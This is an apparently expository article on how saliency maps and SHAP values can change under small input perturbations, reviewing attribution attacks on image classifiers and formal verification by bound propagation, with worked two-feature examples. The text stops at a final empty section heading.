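# Robustness of feature attributions such as SHAP to small input perturbations, and its formal verification

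## Attribution scores, small perturbations and proofs about networks

A feature attribution is a vector that gives each input feature of a machine-learning model a score for its contribution to one output. For a model that predicts loan default, the features might be income, age and past arrears. For an image classifier, they are the pixels, and software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the image, called a saliency map. Developers use attributions to debug models, and a lender or doctor may use them to justify or question a single decision.

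*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) showed that when two images differ only by noise too faint to see, and a network puts both in the same class, the feature attributions for the two predictions can still differ. Since then, some researchers have searched for small changes to the input that produce large changes in the attribution. Others have used formal verification, which involves proving properties of programs, to show that no such change exists within a stated distance of a given input.

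### Gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP values

Let $f$ be the model, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ an input with $d$ features, and $f(x)$ a single number, such as the network's score for one class. The simplest attribution is the input gradient,

$$\nabla f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(x), \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}(x)\right),$$

whose $i$-th entry is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes and the others stay fixed. Ghorbani and colleagues take absolute values and divide by their sum, so that only the relative sizes matter.

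A gradient describes the function only in the immediate vicinity of $x$, which can be misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. Its output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore 0, and the only feature in the model gets no credit for an output that it alone raised from 0 to 1. Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares $x$ with a baseline input $b$ (for images, often an all-black one) and accumulates the gradient along the straight line from $b$ to $x$:

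$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr)\, d\alpha .$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(b)$. In the one-variable example, with baseline 0, the feature gets a score of 1.

SHAP values come from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are features. A coalition $S$ is a set of features treated as present while the rest are absent, and a value function $v(S)$ gives the model's output for that coalition. The score of feature $i$ is

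$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The fraction is the probability that, in a random ordering of the features, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is also the average, over all orderings, of the change in $v$ when $i$ is added to the features before it. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the name SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that, for a fixed value function, these are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores and a constant offset sum to the output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change of model raises its contribution or leaves it the same. The sum runs over $2^{d-1}$ coalitions, and exact computation for neural networks is intractable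 in general (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026, *Verified SHAP*), so most software estimates it.

Integrated gradients and SHAP values are different quantities, though they often agree. For $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$, baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients assign the whole output to $x_1$, the feature that sets the minimum, while Shapley values assign half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

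### What it means to remove a feature

A network with $d$ inputs needs $d$ numbers, so its output for a coalition that leaves some inputs out is undefined until the missing inputs are given values. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) describes three common conventions, all of which average the model's output over some choice of replacement values. Here $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ denotes the input that takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and the others from $z$.

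- Baseline removal uses one fixed reference input $b$, so that $v(S) = f(x_S; b_{\bar S})$.
- Marginal removal draws the replacements from the data without regard to the features still present: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\,[f(x_S; z_{\bar S})]$. In practice $z$ runs over a background set of training examples.
- Conditional removal draws only replacements that fit the features still present: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.

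Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version and derived the marginal and baseline versions as approximations. If the features are statistically independent, the conditional average equals the marginal one. If the model is also linear, averaging its output over replacement values gives the same result as using their mean as a baseline. Real features are rarely independent and neural networks are not linear, so the three versions generally produce different scores for the same prediction.

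With a baseline, the scores depend on a choice that may be arbitrary. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model with an all-zero baseline and a gender feature. When the data encode male as 0, a man's gender gets a score of 0; when they encode male as 1, in an otherwise equivalent model, it gets −10. Marginal removal avoids dependence on a single reference, but it creates inputs that may never occur. If $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data, as in an example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), removing one of them can produce an input such as $(1, 0)$, far from the training data.

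Conditional removal stays close to the data, but it can give credit to features the function ignores and can be sensitive to noise. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) consider the function $y^2$ of two features $x$ and $y$, on data where nearly all points have $x = 1$ and a rare one sits at $(5, 5)$. At that rare point $x$ and $y$ each get a score of about 11.25, although the function ignores $x$, because $x = 5$ implies $y = 5$ in this data. They also fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients and estimated the conditional averages by exact matching within the data. Adding a tiny amount of noise there gives all ten features identical scores, because no two patients share a value any more. Smoothing the data reduces this sensitivity, but it is unclear how much smoothing to use. A claim that SHAP is stable is therefore incomplete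 unless the value function is specified.

### A two-feature example

A very small network shows how differently two attributions can behave at the same place. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

with baseline $(0, 0)$. This is a single neuron with the standard activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into 0. The output is flat below the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and rises steadily above it. Take one point on either side, $A = (0.49, 0.49)$ and $B = (0.51, 0.51)$.

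At $A$, the sum inside the maximum is $0.49 + 0.49 - 1 = -0.02$. The output is 0 and stays 0 for any tiny change in either feature, so the gradient is $(0, 0)$. At $B$, the sum is $+0.02$. The output is 0.02 and grows one for one with each feature, so the gradient is $(1, 1)$.

For the SHAP values with baseline removal, four outputs suffice:

| Coalition | Input to the network | Output for $A$ | Output for $B$ |
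|---|---|---|---|
| none | $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| feature 1 | $(x_1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| feature 2 | $(0, x_2)$ | 0 | 0 |
| both | $(x_1, x_2)$ | 0 | 0.02 |

With two features there are two orders, each with weight one half. For $A$ every difference is zero and the SHAP values are $(0, 0)$. For $B$,

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\,(0 - 0) + \tfrac12\,(0.02 - 0) = 0.01,$$

and $\phi_2$ is the same by symmetry. The SHAP values have moved from $(0, 0)$ to $(0.01, 0.01)$ while the gradient has jumped from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. Integrated gradients side with SHAP here. On the way from the baseline to $B$ the gradient is 1 only for the last stretch, from $\alpha = 1/1.02$ onwards, which gives $0.51 \times (1 - 1/1.02) = 0.01$ per feature.

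Between $(0.5 - t,\ 0.5 - t)$ and $(0.5 + t,\ 0.5 + t)$, the gradient changes by $(1, 1)$ however small $t$ is, while the SHAP values change by $(t, t)$, half the change in each feature. The SHAP values are Lipschitz continuous along this line: the ratio of their change to the change in the input never exceeds a fixed number, the Lipschitz constant. The gradient has no such constant. Sarpong and Commey list Lipschitz stability among the properties one may require of an attribution, and report that raw gradients fail it in practice. SHAP values can still change a lot under a small perturbation. If $f$ is multiplied by 1,000, they move from $(0, 0)$ to $(10, 10)$ when $t = 0.01$.

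### The robustness question

In general form, the question is how far the attribution can move when the input moves a little and the prediction stays put. Write $\phi(x)$ for any attribution of $f$ at $x$, $D$ for a measure of distance between two attributions, and $\varepsilon$ for the perturbation budget. The worst case is

$$M = \max_{x'}\ D\bigl(\phi(x), \phi(x')\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{class}(x') = \mathrm{class}(x).$$

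Ghorbani and colleagues posed the problem in this form and measured a perturbation by its largest change to any single pixel, the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Other work uses the Euclidean length, $\ell_2$. The inputs within the budget make up the perturbation set. The predicted class must stay the same because an explanation ought to change when the decision does. In the two-feature example, a classifier that labels an input positive when $f$ exceeds 0.1 gives $A$ and $B$ the same label, and $B$ lies within a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.02$ per feature. Lin and colleagues distinguish this problem from one in which the input stays fixed and someone alters the model, for instance to hide its reliance on a sensitive feature.

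Much depends on $D$. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) finds two broad habits in the literature: some researchers relate the sensitivity of attributions to gradients and Lipschitz continuity, and others compare rankings. The simplest ranking measure is top-$k$ overlap, the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that remain among the top $k$ after the perturbation. Rank correlations use the whole order. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ranks features by absolute score and gives the two usual formulas. Spearman's $\rho$ is

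$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (R_i - R'_i)^2}{d(d^2 - 1)},$$

where $R_i$ and $R'_i$ are the ranks of feature $i$ before and after. Kendall's $\tau$ counts pairs of features: the number of pairs that keep their order, minus the number that swap, divided by the number of all pairs. Both run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Two further measures work on the scores themselves. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two score vectors, and ignores their overall size. Squared error sums the squared differences feature by feature.

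These measures can disagree completely about the same pair of attributions, as two invented cases with three features show:

| Measure | (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) becomes (0.49, 0.50, 0.01) | (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) becomes (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 |
| Spearman's $\rho$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Kendall's $\tau$ | 0.33 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.9998 | 0.74 |
| Squared error | 0.0002 | 0.376 |

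In the left-hand case, the scores barely change, but a different feature ranks first. In the right-hand case, the dominant feature loses more than half its score, but every ranking measure indicates perfect stability. In the two-feature network, cosine similarity is undefined at $A$, where both the gradient and the SHAP vector are zero. A bound on one measure does not necessarily provide useful information about another.

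### Why a failed attack is not a proof

An attribution attack searches the perturbation set for an input $x'$ that makes $D$ large. If it finds one, the attribution for the original input is not robust, which anyone can check by running the model on $x'$. If it fails, such an $x'$ may still exist. An attack therefore gives only a lower bound on $M$. A certificate is a proof that no input in the perturbation set changes the attribution by more than a stated amount, so it gives an upper bound.

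A search can miss a small perturbation that changes the attribution a lot. Attacks usually compute which small change to the input would increase $D$, take a step in that direction, and repeat. When the attribution is itself a gradient, this direction depends on the second derivative of the network, which for a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere. An attack that starts at $A$ therefore has no direction to follow and stays there, although changing each feature by just over 0.01 would flip the gradient from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. Ghorbani and colleagues ran into this problem and replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation when computing their steps. Without that replacement, someone could have wrongly concluded from the failed attack that the gradients of ReLU networks are very robust.

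A verifier is an algorithm that tries to settle such questions by proof. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) let it return true, false or unknown for a property such as "every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ gets the same class". The verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it returns true. It is complete if it returns true whenever the property holds, given enough time. These two requirements are independent. For example, a program that runs an attack and returns true when the attack finds no bad input is complete, as Szász and colleagues point out, because the attack cannot find a bad input where none exists. The program is not sound, so its answer of true cannot serve as a certificate.

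A verifier that is sound but incomplete can be trusted when it returns "true", but when it returns "unknown" the property may or may not hold. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) divides the field along these lines. Constraint-based methods translate the network and the property into logical and arithmetical constraints and solve them, which makes these methods complete but slow. Abstraction-based methods run the network on a whole set of inputs at once and accept some imprecision.

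### Bound propagation

Most abstraction-based methods use bound propagation, which starts from limits on the input and computes guaranteed limits on the output of each layer in turn. In the interval version, the lower limit of a weighted sum uses the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight; the upper limit does the reverse. The method then applies ReLU to both limits. In the two-feature network, if both features range over $[0.49, 0.51]$, the sum $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ lies in $[-0.02, 0.02]$ and the output in $[0, 0.02]$, which is the exact output range.

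Interval arithmetic rarely works this well in larger networks, because it ignores how values depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both compute $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and the output subtracts one from the other. The true output is always 0. Interval arithmetic uses only the fact that each neuron lies in $[0.98, 1.02]$, so it puts the difference in $[-0.04, 0.04]$. Over many layers this slack can build up until the bound is vacuous, meaning true but too loose to rule anything out. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that interval bounds can be quite weak for general networks. They obtained tight bounds by using them in training, which is little help to someone who has to certify an existing network.

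Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) enclose each activation function between two straight lines and carry these lines back, layer by layer, until the output has upper and lower bounds that are linear functions of the input. The maximum and minimum of a linear function over a perturbation set are easy to compute. In the subtraction example, the two neurons both reduce to $x_1 + x_2$ and cancel.

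ReLU causes difficulty only where the sign of its input $z$ is undecided, meaning that $z$ has a negative lower limit $l$ and a positive upper limit $u$. The upper line then runs from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$, and the lower line is $\alpha z$ for some slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $l = -0.02$ and $u = 0.02$, the upper line is $0.5z + 0.01$. At $z = 0$ it allows an output of 0.01 where the true output is 0, and such gaps add up from layer to layer. Branch-and-bound removes them by splitting the problem into cases. The usual step, described in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), is to choose an undecided neuron and treat $z \ge 0$ and $z \le 0$ separately, since ReLU is exactly linear in each case. With enough splits the method becomes complete, but $n$ undecided neurons can require up to $2^n$ cases, so whether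 it finishes depends largely on which neurons it splits.

Exact methods take much longer than approximate ones. Zhang and colleagues report that Reluplex, an early exact solver, could take several hours to find the smallest class-changing perturbation of one input to a network of 300 neurons. Their own method, which uses linear bounds, took about a minute on one processor core to certify a safe distance, though not the largest one, for networks of over 10,000 neurons. Current tools combine the two ideas. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. The competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gives nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong result. When tools disagree,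 the one that reports a counterexample must prove its result, since it can produce the offending input.

Even a sound verifier usually proves properties of an idealised network that computes with real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. Szász and colleagues built networks designed to behave differently depending on the precision or order of operations, and these networks misled every verifier the team tested. This requires a malicious designer, so it is no reason to distrust certificates for ordinary networks, but it shows that a proof about the idealised network may not hold for the deployed one.

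A more basic difficulty for attributions is that standard robustness checks bound the network's output, and an attribution is a different function of the input. The gradient is the network's derivative, and a SHAP value is a weighted sum of the network's outputs on many inputs with some features replaced. In the two-feature example, $[0, 0.02]$ is the tightest possible bound on the output over the perturbation set, but the gradient is $(0, 0)$ at one point in that set and $(1, 1)$ at another.

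## Ghorbani and colleagues: changing a saliency map without changing the label

Ghorbani and colleagues posted their study in 2017 and published it in 2019. They motivate it with the example of a doctor who uses a network to read pathology images. The network predicts a malignant tumour, the saliency map highlights one part of the image, and the doctor examines that part. If a second image looks identical and gets the same prediction, but its map highlights a different part, the doctor no longer has a good reason to examine either part. Researchers already knew that tiny changes to an image could change a network's prediction. As far as Ghorbani and colleagues knew, nobody had tried to change the explanation without changing the prediction.

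### The attack

The attack starts from the original image $x$ and takes a fixed number of steps. Each step computes how the dissimilarity $D$ between the original map and the current one depends on every pixel, and moves each pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases $D$:

$$x^{(p)} = \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\Bigl(x^{(p-1)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla D(x, x^{(p-1)})\bigr)\Bigr).$$

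Here the attack takes the gradient with respect to the current image and clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. It does not check whether the predicted class changes during these steps. After the last step, it discards every intermediate image that the network classifies differently from the original and returns the remaining image with the largest $D$. The network's score for the original label can rise or fall as long as the label stays the same.

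The attacker can pursue three aims, each with its own $D$. Let $R(x)$ be the attribution, scaled as before to sum to 1, and let $x'$ be the perturbed image.

- The top-$k$ attack demotes the $k$ pixels that originally scored highest. If $B$ is the set of those pixels, $D = -\sum_{i \in B} R(x')_i$.
- The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass $C$, the average pixel position weighted by score, as far as possible: $D = \|C(x') - C(x)\|_2$.
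- The targeted attack concentrates the scores in a region $A$ of the attacker's choice: $D = \sum_{i \in A} R(x')_i$.

The top-$k$ attack lowers a sum of scores instead of directly reducing the overlap between two top-$k$ sets, because the overlap is a count that changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient. The targeted attack controls only where the scores are concentrated, while later work made the map resemble an arbitrary picture.

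The search requires a smooth approximation of ReLU because the second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere. Ghorbani and colleagues use softplus, $\log(1 + e^z)$, which is close to ReLU for large positive or negative $z$ but curves gradually in between. The slope of softplus is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, which changes at the rate $\sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$. At point $A$ of the two-feature network, where $z = -0.02$, the slope is 0.495 and increases at a rate of 0.25 per unit of $z$. A search that starts at $A$ is therefore no longer stuck. It raises both features and soon crosses the line where the ReLU gradient jumps.

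The attack uses softplus only to help choose its steps. The resulting images also changed the saliency maps of the original ReLU network, so they are real counterexamples even if softplus approximates ReLU poorly.

### What the experiments found

The main experiment used 512 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small pre-trained convolutional network, classified correctly. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked the simple gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the output score back through the layers in proportion to these differences. Each attack ran for 300 steps with $\alpha = 0.5$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of $\varepsilon = 8$ is about 3% of the range. For comparison, they also added noise that moved every pixel up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random.

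Random noise alone changed the saliency maps substantially. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after the noise overlapped by less than 30% on average for all three methods. The noisy maps were still related to the originals, because two unrelated maps would overlap by only about 2% on SqueezeNet's input of about 50,000 pixels.

This figure overstates how much a viewer would notice. Ghorbani and colleagues observe that random noise changed local patches of the maps without substantially changing their overall shape. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) argue that top-$k$ overlap penalises even reasonable local shifts, which makes random noise look like a strong attack. If every high score in a finely speckled map moved one pixel to the right, the overlap could fall to zero while the map looked the same. The result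 is a good reason not to rely on individual pixels, but it does not show that noise moves the highlighted region.

The deliberate attacks changed the maps significantly even at $\varepsilon = 2$. The top-$k$ and mass-centre attacks lowered top-1,000 overlap and rank correlation by about the same amount, and by far more than random noise did. The mass-centre attack moved the centre of mass furthest, and Ghorbani and colleagues found that the size of this shift agreed best with their own impression of how much a map had changed. They picture one example for each method, and in these the network became more confident in its original label while the map stopped making sense.

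Integrated gradients were the hardest to attack on every measure. This fits the two-feature example, where averaging along a path turned a jump in the gradient into a small change. Integrated gradients were still vulnerable, though, and one of the pictured examples is an integrated-gradients map.

Larger networks and explanations other than pixel scores are also vulnerable. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) repeats the top-$k$ attack on ResNet-50 with budgets from 2 to 16, and finds that attributions averaged over noisy copies of the image are more robust than simple gradients or integrated gradients. *eXIAA* (2025) extends such attacks to a vision transformer, using features taken from images of the runner-up class. Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by ranking the training images that mattered most to it. At $\varepsilon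 = 8$, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

### Why the gradient can move while the score stays put

Ghorbani and colleagues explain these results with the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the class score $S$. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta .$$

A linear model $S = w \cdot x$ has the same gradient, $w$, at every input, so its Hessian is zero and no perturbation can change its saliency map. An attack on the gradient can therefore succeed only against a non-linear model, whereas an attack on the prediction can succeed even against a linear one.

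The simplest non-linear case is one neuron, $S = g(w \cdot x)$, with a smooth activation function $g$. The gradient is $g'(w \cdot x)\,w$ and the Hessian is $g''(w \cdot x)\,w w^\top$. Dividing the change in the $i$-th entry of the gradient by the entry itself gives

$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i} = (w \cdot \delta)\,\frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)} .$$

An attacker who may change each input by up to $\varepsilon$ maximizes $w \cdot \delta$ by choosing $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which gives $w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Ghorbani and colleagues assume that preprocessing and training keep the Euclidean lengths of $x$ and $w$ fixed, so the fraction on the right does not depend on the number of inputs $d$. If $w$ has length 1 and its weights are all the same size, $\|w\|_1 = \sqrt{d}$. That is about 55 for CIFAR-10,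 whose small images have 3,072 input values each, and about 390 for SqueezeNet's ImageNet inputs. The same $\varepsilon$ would therefore produce a relative change about seven times as large on ImageNet. Ghorbani and colleagues did find CIFAR-10 maps harder to attack, but they used a different network for those images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension.

The right-hand side of the one-neuron formula does not depend on $i$, so every entry of the gradient grows or shrinks by the same factor. The scaling that Ghorbani and colleagues apply removes this factor, so the formula cannot explain changes in the map or in the ranking of the pixels. It also does not explain the effect of random noise. With random signs, $w \cdot \delta$ is typically about $\varepsilon$ times the Euclidean length of $w$, which stays the same however many inputs there are.

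For the pattern of the map to change, the network needs at least two neurons. With $h$ of them, $S = \sum_j v_j\, g(w_j \cdot x)$, and the gradient is a mixture of their weight vectors:

$$\nabla S = \sum_{j=1}^{h} v_j\, g'(w_j \cdot x)\, w_j .$$

If the weight vectors are orthogonal, a perturbation along $w_k$ changes only neuron $k$'s share of the mixture, so the map shifts towards or away from that neuron's pattern.

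The same model shows how the saliency map can change while the label stays the same. With one neuron, the same perturbation changes both the gradient and the score most, so an attacker cannot change the gradient without changing the score. With several neurons, the gradient changes fastest along a single $w_k$, while the score changes fastest along the whole mixture. If 100 neurons contribute equally to the mixture, the angle between these two directions is about 84 degrees.

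Ghorbani and colleagues measured this angle for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They first retrained their network with softplus to obtain a usable Hessian, and the network's accuracy stayed at 73%. The direction that most changed the score was generally close to perpendicular to the direction that most changed the attribution. If an attacker moves an image a small distance $t$ along the second direction, the gradient changes in proportion to $t$ but the score only in proportion to $t^2$. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are typically within a degree or two of perpendicular, so the near-right angles are unsurprising. They suggest that the two directions are largely unrelated, which is enough for the attack to work.

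If curvature makes saliency maps fragile, limiting it should make them more robust. Ghorbani and colleagues sketch an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. The bound is a product over layers, where each layer contributes the squared norm of its weight matrix times the Lipschitz constant of the activation's derivative, $g'$. They propose penalising large weight norms in training, but call the calculation suggestive because such bounds are rarely tight. The bound is infinite for ReLU because ReLU's slope jumps at zero.

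### Has the attribution method failed?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists the instability that Ghorbani and colleagues found among the failures of interpretability methods. Their own published account is more careful and attributes the instability to the network. A saliency map measures how sensitive the network is at one input, so the maps before and after a perturbation can both be correct. If they differ greatly, the network's sensitivity changes greatly over a short distance. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) also attributes the instability to the network, specifically to the highly uneven decision boundaries of trained models.

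This defence is right for the simple gradient. In the two-feature network, the gradient differs between $A$ and $B$ because the function is flat at one point and sloping at the other. A method that returned the same vector for both would give the wrong slope at one of them.

There is also direct evidence that a model can keep its prediction while relying on different words. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a two-stage model to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The first stage selects about 20% of the words and the second receives only those, so the selection shows what information the decision used, without any attribution method. Ju and colleagues then replaced words with near-synonyms, searching for versions that kept the predicted label but changed the selection. When they altered 10% of the words, 31.8%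 of the sentences had a version that shared no selected words with the original. When they altered 20%, the share was 50.5%. They counted synonyms as the same word in these comparisons.

A faithful attribution would have to change in those cases. But the result comes from a model built to select words and a search designed to find different selections. It shows that an unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning, especially with only two classes, but it doesn't show how often an attack on an image classifier changes the reasoning.

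Another way to locate the fault is to keep the method fixed and change the network. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) applies the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues to integrated gradients on networks trained normally and networks trained to keep their attributions stable. Attributions were very fragile for the normally trained networks and much less so for the others, which suggests that the fault lies in the network. General-purpose robust training is a less dependable remedy. Kamath and colleagues found that training on adversarial inputs made attributions more robust on small datasets but not on larger ones.

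Robustness also depends on the attribution method. On the same SqueezeNet, integrated gradients withstood attack better than the simple gradient. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), the instability score of Grad-CAM++, which builds its map from a network's internal features, is 0.19 on a convolutional network and 17.18 on a vision transformer. On another transformer, which limits attention to small windows, Grad-CAM++ is as stable as the older Grad-CAM. A few extreme images account for much of the 17.18, but the comparison suggests that stability depends on the combination of method and network.

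The weakness of this defence is that it would excuse almost any method, since any fixed formula gives the correct value of that formula at both inputs, even if it explains nothing. To show that a method has failed, one needs a case in which the attribution changes and the model's behaviour does not. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) constructed one in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They added a constant to every input and adjusted the network's first layer to cancel it, so that the new network treats each shifted image exactly as the old one treated the original. The gradient is the same in both networks, but several other methods gave different attributions, which a change in the network's behaviour cannot explain.

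Attribution attacks hold only the label fixed, so they do not provide this kind of control. Some researchers have therefore proposed stricter definitions of similar inputs. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, show a small network in which some perturbed points keep their class but have internal representations like those of the other class. They argue that an explanation should change in such cases, so they divide the change in the attribution by the change in the representation or the output. *Rethinking Robustness* requires the score of the predicted class to stay within a set distance of the original. Under an older sensitivity measure, integrated gradients ranked last for a CIFAR-10 network with 83.9% accuracy and fourth for one with 56.9%, so the measure partly reflected how well the network had been trained. Under the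 new measure, the methods ranked in the same order for both networks.

Similar outputs still do not guarantee similar behaviour. The outputs at $A$ and $B$ are 0 and 0.02, close enough to pass most thresholds, but the gradients there correctly differ.

For some purposes, instability is unavoidable. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) considers attributions that show people which way to change their features to get a better decision. It proves that for some continuous models, no attribution can always do this and also vary continuously with the input. For example, suppose a model with one feature, $x$, accepts applicants when $x$ is at least 1 or at most −1, and an applicant can change $x$ by at most 1. An applicant slightly below 0 can succeed only by decreasing $x$, and one slightly above 0 only by increasing it. The attribution must therefore be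 negative just below 0 and positive just above it, so if it is continuous it must be zero at $x = 0$. An applicant at 0 could succeed by moving either way, but the attribution would not indicate a direction.

How much the instability matters depends on what the attribution is for. Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, argues that robustness is desirable to the extent that people want explanations to reveal real patterns in the world. An engineer debugging a network may not need it, because two correct but very different maps for nearly identical images are useful information about the network. A doctor, however, wants to learn about the tumour. Instruments have finite precision, so the same tissue could have produced many slightly different images. If the map depends on which one the scanner recorded, it is weak evidence about where to look, even if it matches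 the network's gradient perfectly.

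## Dombrowski and colleagues: making an attribution match a chosen picture

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, alter an image so that its explanation map resembles a picture chosen in advance, while the network's probabilities for all classes stay nearly constant. The attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues only demote the highest-scoring pixels or push the scores towards another region, and they hold only the predicted label fixed. In the opening example of Dombrowski and colleagues, the altered photograph looks like the original, but its explanation map spells out a sentence stating that the explanation was manipulated.

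### The two-part loss

Let $g(x)$ be the vector of network outputs for an image $x$, $h(x)$ its attribution map and $h^t$ the target map. The attack searches for an image $x'$ that makes the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2 .$$

The first term shrinks as the map approaches the target, and the second shrinks as the outputs approach their original values, with $\gamma$ setting the balance between them. The search runs gradient descent for 1,500 steps with most attribution methods and clips pixels to the valid range. The loss does not limit the size of the perturbation, so the results are not for a fixed budget $\varepsilon$. Dombrowski and colleagues checked afterwards how similar the original and perturbed images were.

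As in the earlier attack, ReLU's second derivative of zero would stall the search. Dombrowski and colleagues replace ReLU with a softplus function that has an adjustable sharpness $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\bigl(1 + e^{\beta z}\bigr).$$

The softplus in the previous section has $\beta = 1$, and a larger $\beta$ brings it closer to ReLU. For most attribution methods, Dombrowski and colleagues raise $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during the search. They then test the finished image on the original ReLU network.

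### How closely the maps matched

The main experiment used VGG-16, a pre-trained convolutional network, and six attribution methods. Three were the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients. The others change how scores pass back through the layers:

- Guided backpropagation discards negative components of the gradient on the way.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation divides each neuron's score among its inputs according to their positive contributions.
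- Pattern attribution multiplies the weights by patterns learned from data.

For each method, Dombrowski and colleagues ran the attack 100 times on random pairs of ImageNet photographs. One photograph in each pair supplied the target map, and the attack altered the other. In one pair, the attack gave a picture of a dog the explanation of a picture of a cat.

Every altered image kept its label, and the median change in the output vector was about 0.001. Dombrowski and colleagues compared the new maps with their targets using Pearson correlation, mean squared error and structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. The maps closely resembled their targets on all three measures. Results were comparable for gradient maps on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports targeted attacks of this kind on CLIP, a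 model that matches images with text, by an attacker with only partial knowledge of the system.

*Rethinking Robustness* objects to tests that ignore changes in the output. This objection barely applies here, because the second term of the loss keeps the outputs almost equal.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the target map as arbitrary, but they only found perturbations for the targets they tried and did not prove that every map can be produced. In the two-feature network, for example, the gradient is always a multiple of $(1, 1)$, so no perturbation can make it larger for one feature than for the other. Sarpong and Commey say the attacks can make the change in the map arbitrarily large, which cannot be literally true of a fixed ReLU network because its gradient takes only finitely many values.

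### Curvature of the surface of equal output

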